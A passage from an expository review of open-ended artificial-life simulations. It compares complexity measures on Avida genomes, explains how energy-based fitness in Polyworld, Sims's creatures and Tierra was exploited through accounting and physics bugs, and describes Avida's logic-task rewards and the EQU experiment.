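The main argument for the simpler filter is practical, as it needs only a record of who descended from whom. Dolson and colleagues also see drift as an important part of evolution that an experimenter may not want to remove, and they suggest that using both methods may be worthwhile. The test for informative sites gives some further protection. If nothing in a genome affects fitness, no site is informative, so all genomes reduce to the same empty sequence and novelty stops after the first measurement.

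The filter is a good first check for most builders. If it shows lasting novelty, they can repeat the analysis with a much longer *t*, which should remove more of the lucky lineages than of the useful ones. If the novelty remains, a shadow is worth the effort.

### Three strings to compare

Counting informative sites is one of many proposed ways to measure complexity. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, found no basic agreement on what complexity is, even after two decades of research on complex systems. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, give an example that helps explain why. An animal that has just died still has its genome and anatomy but no behaviour, so whether it is still complex depends on which of these one measures.

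Avida is a good place to compare the measures because *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested every possible program of eight instructions. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, of these programs. Of these, 914 can copy themselves, while no program of seven instructions can.

The comparison below uses three strings:

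- *aaaaaaaa* is repetitive. The letter *a* stands for an instruction that does nothing.
- *qkdzmsyh* is a random-looking string. It cannot copy itself, because all 914 replicators contain *v*, *w* and *x*, which copy an instruction, reserve memory for an offspring and split the offspring off.
- *vwvfgxgb* is a working genome. When C G and colleagues put all 914 replicators into one population, the descendants of this one took over in 49 runs out of 200, more than for any other.

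Writing out any eight letters takes 8 × log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 37.6 bits.

### Kolmogorov complexity and compressed size

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million copies of the letter *a* have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. Noise has the highest complexity, because no program that prints a truly random string is much shorter than the string itself.

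No program can calculate this quantity for every string. It also depends on the choice of programming language, which has a negligible effect for very long strings but a large one for strings of eight letters, so exact figures for the three strings would mean little. Among longer strings of the same kinds, noise would score highest and repetition lowest.

In practice, researchers use compressed size. LZW, a compression method in the same Lempel–Ziv (LZ) family as the one behind ZIP files, reads a string once and uses a single code for any chunk it has already stored. Starting with codes for the 26 letters, it splits *aaaaaaaa* into *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and *aa*, which takes 4 codes. Neither the working genome nor the noise contains the same pair of letters twice, so both take 8 codes.

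Compression can also miss real order, since LZW finds no pattern in the digits of π. High-order entropy, a later measure, subtracts compressed size from ordinary entropy so that noise scores low, but it does not measure whether a string does anything either.

### The assembly index and the dispute over it

Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed with colleagues, measures an object by its assembly index. This is the smallest number of joins needed to build the object from its basic parts, when anything already built can be reused without rebuilding it. The string *aaaaaaaa* needs three: two single letters make *aa*, two of those make *aaaa*, and two of those make the whole string. The working genome and the random string have no repeated pieces to reuse, so they tie again, at seven joins each.

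The theory therefore also counts copies. Chance is unlikely to produce many identical copies of something that takes many steps to build, so finding them suggests selection. This inference makes sense for molecules found on another planet, but in a simulated world the designer may have supplied the copying. A program that printed *qkdzmsyh* a million times would produce the same evidence.

Critics say the assembly index is just compression under a new name. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) equate it with the size of the smallest context-free grammar for the object, meaning the shortest set of rewriting rules that generates it. They conclude that the index belongs to the LZ family and is equivalent to Shannon entropy. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant*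 (2024) adds that entropy and LZW give the same or better results on the same data. One defence of the index is that calculating it is intractable, whereas LZW is easy. The critics reply in the same paper that the index is still an estimate of entropy.

The example strings partly support the critics. LZW gives 4, 8 and 8, and the assembly index gives 3, 7 and 7, so the ranking is the same. But for 1,024 copies of the letter *a*, the index is only 10, because each join can double the length, while LZW uses 45 codes. Both numbers are tiny compared with 1,024, so the equivalence can only mean that the measures behave alike as strings get longer. For judging a simulated world, the dispute matters less than the fact that neither measure distinguishes a working genome from noise.

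### Logical depth and sophistication

Charles Bennett's logical depth is a theoretical measure that avoids giving noise a high score. It is the time that the shortest program for a string takes to run. The shortest program for a random string just prints it, so it runs quickly, as does a loop that prints *aaaaaaaa*. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to produce it. An animal's genome might be deep if the shortest program for it were one that simulated its evolution.

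Koppel's sophistication splits the shortest description of a string into a general rule and the data the rule needs, and measures only the length of the rule. Noise has a sophistication close to zero because its rule is "print the data". Repetitive strings also have low sophistication because their rule is trivial.

The working genome also scores low on both measures, because no program for producing it is much shorter or quicker than one that prints its eight letters directly. A million digits of π starting at the trillionth place are very deep, as far as anyone knows, but do nothing. No program can calculate either measure for every string. Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, argue that the complexity of a string is meaningless without an environment in which to interpret it. Even a string of identical letters could represent the whole of *Hamlet* if the code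 for reading it were complicated enough.

### Physical complexity

Adami and Cerf therefore define physical complexity as the amount of information that a genome holds about its environment:

*I*(*S* : *e*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *e*)

*H*(*S*) is the entropy if every sequence is equally likely, and *H*(*S* | *e*) is the entropy of the sequences that work in environment *e*. For eight-letter programs, *H*(*S*) is 37.6 bits. If the 914 replicators are all equally likely, *H*(*S* | *e*) is log<sub>2</sub> 914, or 9.8 bits. The difference is 27.8 bits, which C G and colleagues give as about 5.9 mers, where one mer is the information in one completely determined letter. So the ability to self-copy takes up about six of the eight letters' worth of information that a replicator can hold. The repetitive string and the random one score zero, because neither contains information about how to survive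 in Avida.

The complexity score depends on the environment. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) point out in *Evolution of Biological Complexity* that the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of just under a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it cannot survive there.

Nobody can list all the working genomes of a larger organism, so researchers usually add up the sites one by one. With entropy in mers, a genome of length ℓ has an approximate complexity of

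*C* = ℓ − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *H*(*i*)

where *H*(*i*) is the entropy of site *i* across the population. A site with the same letter in every individual adds 1 to the complexity, and one where all letters are equally common adds nothing. Adami and Cerf used 32 sequences of transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins, from one species of bacterium. They estimated that it holds about 44 nucleotides' worth of information, out of 73. They had to count paired positions only once, because paired positions vary together and a simple sum would count the same variation twice.

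Adami and colleagues then followed this measure in an Avida population of 3,600 programs, each 100 instructions long. In one transition of at most 203 generations, complexity rose by about 6 instructions' worth. They argue that such gains are almost inevitable in a large asexual population if the environment and genome length stay the same, because selection removes any mutation that destroys useful information. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, point out that this definition of complexity is narrow. The fixed length may also matter, because a program that can shrink may replace a long copying routine with a shorter one. This could explain why complexity fell in the empty Avida environment that Dolson and colleagues tested.

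The site-by-site score is easy to inflate. A population containing only copies of *aaaaaaaa* has no variation at any site, so it scores the full 8 mers, more than the real replicators. Adami and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They started their population from a single genome, which made early complexity look too high. Later, whenever a useful mutation spread, the useless instructions in the same genome spread with it and looked essential for a while. They advise waiting until mutation has randomized the useless sites. Anything else that keeps a population uniform, such as a very low mutation rate, would also raise the score.

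Pooling sequences from different species causes the opposite error. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* notes that a system with more species would then score lower, because the species differ from one another. The paper recommends calculating complexity for each species separately and adding the results.

An experimenter can avoid relying on the population's variation by making every one-letter mutant of a genome and counting how many still work. The entropy of a site is then the logarithm of the number of letters that work there. This method assumes that sites are independent, which can be badly wrong. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map*, extended the exhaustive search to programs of nine instructions and found 36,171 replicators. The most robust one has 74 one-letter mutants that can copy themselves,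 and the most fragile has none. The one-letter test would give the fragile program the full 9 mers of information and the robust one about 6 at most, although both copy themselves. The exact value, calculated from the whole set of replicators, is 5.77 mers.

That exact figure describes the whole set of replicators, not any single one. Adami and C G (2021), in *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, scored single genomes by checking which combinations of letters tend to occur together in known replicators. With combinations of four letters and the full list of replicators, their score separated working programs almost perfectly from broken ones that differed by one letter. With only 36 known replicators, scores based on larger combinations did worse than simpler ones, so a builder would need many working genomes before this method became useful.

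### Functional information

Jack Szostak's functional information starts from a task instead of a population. The experimenter chooses a function *x* and a level of performance *E*<sub>*x*</sub>, and finds *F*(*E*<sub>*x*</sub>), the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. Then

*I*(*E*<sub>*x*</sub>) = −log<sub>2</sub> *F*(*E*<sub>*x*</sub>)

If the function is self-copying, 914 of the 209 billion programs of eight instructions can perform it, which gives 27.8 bits of functional information. This equals the physical complexity, and C G and Adami explain that functional information approximates physical complexity by treating all working sequences as equally likely. Every program achieves at least zero copying, so the repetitive and random strings have 0 bits. Functional information is undefined for programs of seven instructions because none of them can copy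 itself.

Functional information also measures how *well* a genome works. The three fittest of the 914 replicators, including *vwvfgxgb*, each won about 65% of their competitions with the others. If a program must be at least as fit as the weakest of these three to qualify, only 3 programs do, and functional information rises to 36.0 bits. Hazen and colleagues report a similar relationship for RNA molecules that bind to the chemical GTP. Binding ten times as strongly takes about 10 more bits, so molecules that can do it are about a thousand times rarer.

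Functional information sometimes jumps as performance improves. Hazen and colleagues generated 10 million random Avida programs of 300 instructions and counted how often each performed the logic operation NAND. Functional information rose steadily with the count, except for jumps after 48 and 58 executions that appeared every time they repeated the experiment. They suggest that each jump marks the limit of one method, which only programs using another method can exceed. Such jumps would help someone looking for new mechanisms, but Hazen and colleagues do not know whether they occur in other systems.

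The number of bits depends on the chosen function. If the function were "contain as many *a*s as possible", *aaaaaaaa* would have the maximum of 37.6 bits and the working genome would have none. This seriously limits the measure in open-ended evolution, where the most interesting functions are the ones nobody anticipated. Choosing survival or reproduction avoids having to list functions in advance, but the number then does not show which new abilities have evolved.

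The other difficulty is computing time. Testing every program of 15 instructions at a billion per second would take about 50,000 years. Random sampling is much faster when working programs are fairly common. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators, which corresponds to about 24 bits. But each additional bit makes working programs half as common, so the sample has to double. A billion samples cannot measure much more than 30 bits, which is too few for most organisms that a builder would call complex. Genome length also affects the result. Self-copying takes 5.91 mers in programs of eight instructions, 5.77 in programs of nine and about 5.1 in programs of 15, because longer programs have more ways to do it. Comparisons between worlds should therefore use genomes of similar length.

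### Scores and costs

All the measures in the table below that detect function require running organisms in their world or knowing which ones have survived there. For functional information, the function used is self-copying.

| Measure | *aaaaaaaa* | *qkdzmsyh* | *vwvfgxgb* | Registers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | low | high | high | structure only | impossible to compute in general |
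| Compressed size (LZW) | 4 codes | 8 codes | 8 codes | structure only | one quick pass through the string |
| Assembly index | 3 joins | 7 joins | 7 joins | structure only | easy for short strings, intractable for long ones |
| Logical depth | low | low | low | structure only | impossible to compute in general |
| Sophistication | low | low | low | structure only | impossible to compute in general |
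| Informative sites (MODES) | 0 | 0 | at least 2 | function | one fitness test per site |
| Physical complexity | 0 bits | 0 bits | 27.8 bits | function | a varied, well-adapted population for an estimate; a list of all working genomes for the exact value |
| Functional information | 0 bits | 0 bits | 27.8 bits | function, but only the one chosen | a test of every genome, or a random sample that doubles with each bit |

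## Energy as fitness: how it works and how it is exploited

The complexity measures that detect function all take a lot of work to compute. Energy is much easier to measure, because the simulation already stores it as a number for each creature. It also resembles metabolism, and it seems to favour no particular way of life. Rewarding speed will produce fast creatures, but a creature can get energy by grazing, hunting, scavenging or sitting in the light.

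Most worlds that use energy rely on implicit selection. But the designer still decides how much energy each action uses, and creatures evolve in response to those amounts whether or not the designer has thought them through.

### The usual accounts

Pichler (2009), in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, gives a typical set of accounts. Small round creatures use jets on their bodies to move around a flat world, where they feed on patches of energy that regrow. At each time step, a creature's energy *l* changes as follows:

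*l*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *l*<sub>*t*</sub> + Δ*e* − Δ*d* − κ − *C*<sub>o</sub> − *C*<sub>a</sub>

Here Δ*e* is the energy a creature eats and Δ*d* is the damage it takes in collisions. Upkeep, κ, is higher for creatures that can store more energy or have more neural parts. *C*<sub>o</sub> is the energy used by neural activity, and *C*<sub>a</sub> is mainly the energy used by the jets. A creature dies when its energy reaches zero. Producing a child takes 0.6*c* of energy, plus an amount that depends on the size of the neural network, where *c* is the most energy the creature can hold. The child starts with 0.5*c*.

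Selection follows from these sums. Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing a child takes 60 units of energy, and that one creature has 3 units left over at each step while another has 2. The first can have a child every 20 steps and the second every 30. The first creature's descendants will soon outnumber the other's and eat food that the others need. The same sums apply to new machinery. A sensor that uses half a unit per step has to bring in more than half a unit of extra food per step, or its carriers fall behind.

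Creatures in Polyworld, which Yaeger describes in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, use energy in more ways. Every action uses energy, including eating and mating, and so does every neuron and synapse. The program adds a fixed amount and multiplies the total by the creature's strength. Strong creatures do more damage in fights and large ones can store more energy, but both also use it faster. Yaeger hoped these trade-offs would create different niches.

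### Polyworld's cannibals

Two Polyworld creatures have a child when they overlap and both activate their mating neurons. In early versions, the program gave every newborn a good supply of energy, none of it taken from the parents. On the web page *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger reports that, as a result, the creatures stayed close to their birthplace, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. He called them "indolent cannibals". For a while he got no other kind of population, and this began to worry him.

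Killing yielded a lot of energy because each creature has two energy stores. An attack drains only the "health" store, and the victim dies when that store is empty. The carcass then becomes food containing the energy left in the other store. A newborn that died quickly would therefore provide most of the energy it was given at birth to whichever creature ate it.

The table shows the sums for two parents that eat their child. The numbers are invented, since Polyworld's prices vary from run to run.

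| | Parents pay nothing for the child | Parents pay for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Mating (both parents) | −10 | −10 |
| Energy given to the child | 0 | −100 |
| Killing the child | −10 | −10 |
| Eating the carcass | +100 | +100 |
| Parents' balance | +80 | −20 |

When the parents contribute no energy, the program supplies the child's 100 units. If each parent uses 1 unit per step for upkeep, the two can live on this cycle without looking for food, as long as they complete it at least every 40 steps. When the parents have to supply the child's energy themselves, they lose 20 units each time on top of their upkeep, so they need another source of energy.

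Yaeger then made parents supply their children's starting energy from their own. A gene sets the fraction of its energy that a parent gives to each child, and the child starts with the sum of the two contributions. Clusters and moving swarms still formed, but Yaeger reports that the static cannibal populations did not come back, except for occasional flare-ups near the corners of the world, where creatures that move badly tend to collect.

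However, Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of staying put was a ready supply of mates. He had removed the food that dead creatures normally leave behind, and cannibal populations still evolved. This test removed only one of the two sources of easy energy. If newborns were still getting free energy at the time, each birth would have added a well-fed creature that could mate in turn, and the population could have sustained itself without cannibalism. The static populations ended when parents had to supply the energy for their newborns, which suggests that the free energy mattered a lot. The flare-ups in the corners suggest that mates mattered too.

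### Energy that no source has paid for

The cannibals are an example of a general problem. Let *S* be all the energy in the world, whether in creatures, food or carcasses. If the accounts are correct, then over any period

Δ*S* = inflow − losses

where inflow is what sources such as growing food add, and losses are what creatures spend. Now take a cycle of actions that uses no inflow and leaves the food and carcasses as they were. The creatures' own energy can then only fall. If it rises, some step in the cycle has created energy.

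A lineage that gains energy from such a cycle can turn the surplus into offspring and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Once mutation has produced the cycle, selection will therefore favour it, provided that it yields more energy per time step than ordinary feeding. Because this energy, unlike food, does not become scarcer as the population grows, growth stops only at some other limit, such as space or the program's population cap.

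A builder can look for leaks by switching off every energy source and checking that the total energy falls. This test works best on evolved populations, because the random creatures at the start of a run are unlikely to have found the profitable cycle. Polyworld also tracks the difference between the food energy entering the world and the food energy leaving it, which should settle at zero. Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia, prevents the equivalent problem with matter by moving mass without creating or destroying any.

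Carcasses need a separate check. Polyworld sets a minimum amount of food that any dead creature leaves. If this is more than a starving creature has left, its death creates energy. Pichler's world may have a similar gap. Pichler states that reproduction creates no free energy, because a parent spends more energy on a child than the child receives. But the thesis also gives a carcass as much energy as the parent spent. The parent's energy therefore accounts only for the carcass, and the 0.5*c* that the child lived on has no source. Carcasses lose energy over time, which makes the gap harder to exploit.

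### Energy leaks and falling creatures

Creatures can also gain energy from errors in their world's physics. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks and neural networks that drove their joints. A fitness function scored them on measures such as swimming speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, reports that some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

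The cause was the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in steps. It treats speeds and forces as constant during each step, so it goes wrong when they change quickly. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + ω<sup>2</sup>*h*<sup>2</sup>

where *h* is the length of the step and ω is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight with ω = 1 gains about 1% in a hundred steps. With ω = 10, it gains 1% in every step and almost triples its energy in the same time. Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, but the formula helps explain why fast twitching paid so well.

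Other creatures exploited different errors in their simulators. Some of Sims's jumpers knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air. Others moved by hitting themselves with paddles, which worked because the program handled momentum incorrectly. Years later, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and they sank slightly into the ground between time steps. The program corrected this by pushing them upward, so they vibrated across the ground.

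Sims (1994) warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that energy leaks and even rounding errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". His creatures had no energy budget. In a world with one, a leak could give a creature an even greater advantage, because moving without using energy leaves more for offspring.

Sims's falling creatures exploited their starting energy without any bug in the simulation. He scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. Instead, they evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over, and some did somersaults to keep going. A body of mass *m* whose centre of gravity is at height *h* starts with potential energy *mgh*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. Taller bodies started with more of this energy without doing anything to get it, so the starting position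 worked like the free energy that Polyworld gave to newborns. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

The problem came back in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), where creatures competed for control of a cube. Some fell on the cube before their opponents could reach it, so Sims made taller creatures start further back. Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole, and as the head fell, the foot swung up. They scored almost ten times as much as earlier jumpers.

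### Cheap living in Tierra

Even when a simulation accounts for energy correctly, evolution may favour organisms that need less energy over those that evolve new mechanisms. In Tierra, processor time takes the place of energy. Ray started the world with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. When all programs get equal time, shorter ones finish copying themselves sooner, and some runs produced self-copying programs of only 22 instructions.

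An experimenter can reduce this pressure by giving longer programs more time, or can reward programs for performing listed computations, as Avida does. Hoverd and Stepney, in *Energy as a driver of diversity in open-ended evolution*, identify another limitation, which is that Tierra is a "use it or lose it" world. A program cannot save processor time for later or pass a surplus on to its offspring, so other programs cannot evolve to steal saved time.

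Tierra did produce some new mechanisms. A few programs evolved a faster copying loop that handled several instructions on each pass. Parasites also evolved. A common kind had 45 instructions and no copying routine, so it ran a neighbour's. It was little more than half the length of Ray's original program, so it had less to copy. Parasites multiplied while hosts were common and declined when hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance. Then "hyper-parasites" appeared. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself.

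The pressure to save time was the same throughout, so efficiency does not always lead to simpler organisms. Other programs had become a resource, and exploiting them or defending against them was worth some extra code. But this only delayed the stall that every run of Tierra eventually reached.

### Joggers and drifters

Polyworld's first successful population consisted of "joggers", which ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. Their world had no barriers, its edges wrapped around, and food and mates were plentiful, so they ran into enough of both. Later populations included "edge runners", which circled the edge of the world and met mates and dead creatures on the way. "Dervishes" evolved in a world with deadly edges and stayed away from them by turning in circles.

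All these creatures had eyesight, but Yaeger notes that joggers, cannibals, edge runners and dervishes would have behaved just as sensibly without it. More demanding conditions gave better results. In one experiment, food appeared in one quarter of the world at a time. The creatures mostly ignored it at first, but evolved to reach each new patch fairly quickly. In another run, creatures evolved to circle food while eating it, and to follow one another. Both behaviours appeared only after Yaeger had changed the design of the neural networks, so the energy settings were not the only obstacle to them.

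Pichler's creatures had similar tendencies. Pichler and Cañamero, in *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, ran an early version of his world 85 times, and 76 of the runs produced a lasting population. They sorted the creatures into four types:

- Drifters usually have one working jet, so they cannot turn. They slow down or stop when they happen to cross food.
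- Foragers steer toward food.
- Avoiders respond to obstacles but do not steer toward food.
- Allrounders steer toward food and respond to obstacles.

Drifters were usually as small as the program allowed, had short lives and formed the largest populations. They were often the first type to establish itself. Some later evolved into other types, but many populations remained drifters and only refined their bodies. Drifters were a little more sophisticated than joggers because they had to respond to food. The program kept moving the food around, and no population survived by always doing the same thing.

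In most runs of the early version, the creatures were drifters. After Pichler gave them a more flexible system of sensors and jets, most populations became allrounders. Energy still limited survival, so using little energy is not always the winning strategy. But when Pichler put two evolved populations into the same world, one always drove the other to extinction, and the simpler one seemed to do slightly better, if anything.

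### Energy flow as a measure of complexity

Some scientists have gone further and treated energy flow as a sign of complexity. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. The first five figures below are roughly his. The last is a simple calculation for comparison.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
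| Plants | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |
| A 60-watt light bulb weighing 30 grams | 2,000 |

The first five rows follow most people's idea of increasing complexity. But the light bulb scores more than 100 times as high as the brain, because it weighs little and runs hot. The problem remains even among animals. Small mammals burn more energy per kilogram than large ones, so a mouse scores about 20 times as high as an elephant. If a simulated world rewarded this quantity, creatures could raise their scores by twitching on the spot.

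The maximum power principle is about selection instead. In 1922 Alfred Lotka argued that when some energy is going unused, natural selection favours organisms that capture more of it, which raises the total flow of energy through living things. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed the idea and argued that systems which produce the most useful power tend to win. This may require wasting some energy. Suppose a system can take in energy faster if it uses it less efficiently, so that intake is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the efficiency. Useful power is then proportional to

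η(1 − η)

which is highest at an efficiency of 50%. A system that is 90% efficient produces only about a third as much.

The principle may help predict which organisms spread, but it does not imply that they become more complex. A single species of alga covering a pond might capture more light than a varied community. Pichler's simple drifters could support large populations on the same food, which also shows why success at using energy is a poor sign of new machinery.

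### Energy as a source of niches

Energy can still be useful in a simulated world even when it isn't used as a measure. Hoverd and Stepney argue that a flow of energy gives creatures more ways to survive. They tested this by modifying Greg Turk's Sticky Feet, in which creatures are networks of springs and feet that crawl by gripping and slipping. Each creature has a heart and at least one mouth. In Turk's version, a creature whose mouth reaches another's heart eats it and has one child, so every successful creature is a predator.

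The modified world receives a steady flow of energy. Creatures absorb it in proportion to the area of their bodies, but larger bodies need more energy to build and maintain. A creature can store energy, eat another creature to take its store, and split its own store equally with a child. It could therefore live like a plant, a predator, or a bit of both.

Hoverd and Stepney ran more than 40 simulations with over 350,000 creatures. They compared the energy world with a control in which nothing used energy and creatures reproduced only after eating. After 200 mutations from the original genome, the middle half of the creatures in the control had areas of 140 to 238 units. At an energy flow of 80 units, the range was 280 to 2,170, almost 20 times as wide. It was narrower at a flow of 100. Populations always died out at flows below 80, so the widest range appeared close to the minimum flow needed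 for survival.

This suggests that energy should be scarce enough to matter but not so scarce that everything dies. It is weaker evidence for new niches. Creatures gain energy from their area only in the modified world, so we would expect a wider range of areas there. Creatures of different sizes may also live in much the same way. Hoverd and Stepney acknowledge that their creatures remained variations on feet and springs. They attribute this to the fixed rules for describing, growing and mutating a creature, which the energy supply cannot change.

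Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, proposes making energy part of the structure of the world. The basic unit is an "enerstatic" loop, which keeps its energy within a workable range. It spends energy to build parts and falls apart unless it takes in more than it loses. Loops could join into networks, and the environment would also be a loop, building structures to hold any energy not already in use. The total amount of energy would be fixed, so a correct implementation would rule out gifts of energy like Polyworld's. Roachford argues that such a world needs no separate rewards for particular tasks, because anything that fails to maintain itself disappears.

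The proposal includes no experimental results, and it does not remove the advantage of using little energy. A small, low-energy loop might persist just as well as a complicated network. Roachford suggests using a large language model to write new kinds of structure and letting them compete. That might keep the world changing, but some of the novelty would then come from the model.

### Lasting activity in Pichler's ecosystem

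The best evidence in favour of energy-based worlds comes from Pichler's activity statistics. Over about 30 million time steps, averaged across ten runs, mean activity kept rising, new activity was positive and diversity levelled off. This put the system in class 3b, the same class as Geb. Total activity also rose, so the system passes the first step of Channon's test.

Whether it would pass the full test is less clear. Pichler used the mean instead of the median, and the shadow ran alongside the real population without resetting. Each neuron or connection also kept its identity when its settings changed. Pichler acknowledges that this probably made activity look higher, though it may also have hidden some new activity.

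In a separate set of runs, Pichler saw no new behaviour by eye in roughly the second half of the simulated period, although neural complexity continued to rise. Yaeger has also used this statistic as a fitness function in Polyworld. Pichler suspects that the creatures were adapting to one another in ways an observer could not easily recognise, which is possible but cannot be established from the rise in neural complexity alone.

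### A limit or a goal

Needing energy to live is different from having as much of it as possible. If a designer ranked creatures by the energy they held, a creature that ate and then did nothing would score well, and reproducing would lower its score. Most worlds avoid this extreme, but many come close by making creatures reproduce automatically once their energy reaches a threshold. Every extra unit of energy then brings the next child closer, so selection favours the creatures that gain net energy fastest.

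Pichler compared three rules for reproduction. Under the first, a creature had a child when its energy reached a threshold. Under the second, it had a child after surviving for a set time, which was longer if producing a child took more energy relative to the creature's upkeep. Under the third, it had a child when it had filled a separate energy store. Its neural network controlled when to move energy into that store, so the creature could keep the energy for its own survival instead.

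He ran each rule 100 times, ending each run when a lineage reached 1,500 generations, and sorted the resulting populations into seven body types. He measured diversity as the Shannon entropy of the types across runs, which can be at most 2.8 bits.

| Rule for reproduction | Diversity | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaches a threshold | 1.070 bits | Mostly drifters, with no active foraging or obstacle avoidance |
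| Creature survives for a set time | 1.400 bits | Frequent obstacle avoidance, but no active foraging |
| Creature fills a separate store | 2.042 bits | Active foraging and obstacle avoidance, often in the same creature |

The order stayed the same when Pichler used other numbers of body types. He attributes the result to the freedom to trade survival against reproduction. There may be another reason. Under the third rule, most creatures evolved to invest in offspring when energy was present, often by linking their food sensors to reproduction. A sensor already useful for reproduction could later help a creature steer toward food. Creatures still needed energy under the third rule, but gathering it no longer produced children automatically.

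These figures describe differences between runs. Within a run, the creatures were usually all similar and descended from one founder, so the third rule did not produce a varied ecosystem. It did make active foraging more likely to evolve, which matters to anyone trying to evolve new machinery.

Pichler also tried five worlds with 50 or 100 energy sources and between 0 and 100 obstacles, running each 30 times with the third rule. More energy supported larger populations, but diversity hardly changed. The energy supply made a large difference in the Sticky Feet results, but Hoverd and Stepney measured the range of body sizes and found the most variation close to starvation. All five of Pichler's worlds could support lasting populations. Once a world has enough energy to keep creatures alive, a builder may gain more from changing how energy turns into offspring than from changing the amount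 of energy.

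## Rewarding a list of tasks

A builder can reward creatures for performing specified functions instead of letting them gain energy in any way that works. The standard example is Avida, which gives programs extra processor time for performing logic operations on numbers they read from their environment. Harder operations earn more time.

### How Avida pays for logic

The numbers are strings of 32 bits, and the operations work on one position at a time. NAND, for example, gives 0 where both strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 wherever the two strings have the same bit. For the short strings 1100 and 1010, NAND gives 0111 and EQU gives 1001.

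Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, *nand*, does any logic. A program has to build every other function by combining *nand* with instructions that move numbers around. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, set each reward at 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the smallest number of *nand* operations that can perform the function:

| Function | Gives 1 where | *nand* operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
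|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none. Each function is rewarded only once in a program's lifetime. Programs also receive time in proportion to their length, which reduces the advantage that short programs had in Tierra.

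These rewards are hard to get by luck, because all 32 bits of the output have to be right and a random string has about a one in 4 billion chance of matching a given answer. Most things a builder might want to reward are harder to check.

### The EQU experiment

Lenski and colleagues wanted to know how a complex feature such as EQU could evolve. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do no logic. It had 50 instructions, of which 35 did nothing. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the original program's speed. Only the list of rewarded functions differed:

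| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no single function or pair was essential. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

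The populations in the last row had more opportunities to find EQU than those in the first. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, so they tried about 21 million genotypes on average, compared with 12 million. EQU is clearly much harder to evolve this way, but fifty failures don't prove it's impossible, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6% per run.

Lenski and colleagues then traced the ancestry of the most common program at the end of one successful run. Its lineage had changed genetically 344 times, and EQU appeared at the 111th change.

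| Part of the lineage | Helpful steps | Neutral steps | Harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 111 | 45 | 48 | 18 |
| Steps 112 to 344 | 62 | 132 | 39 |

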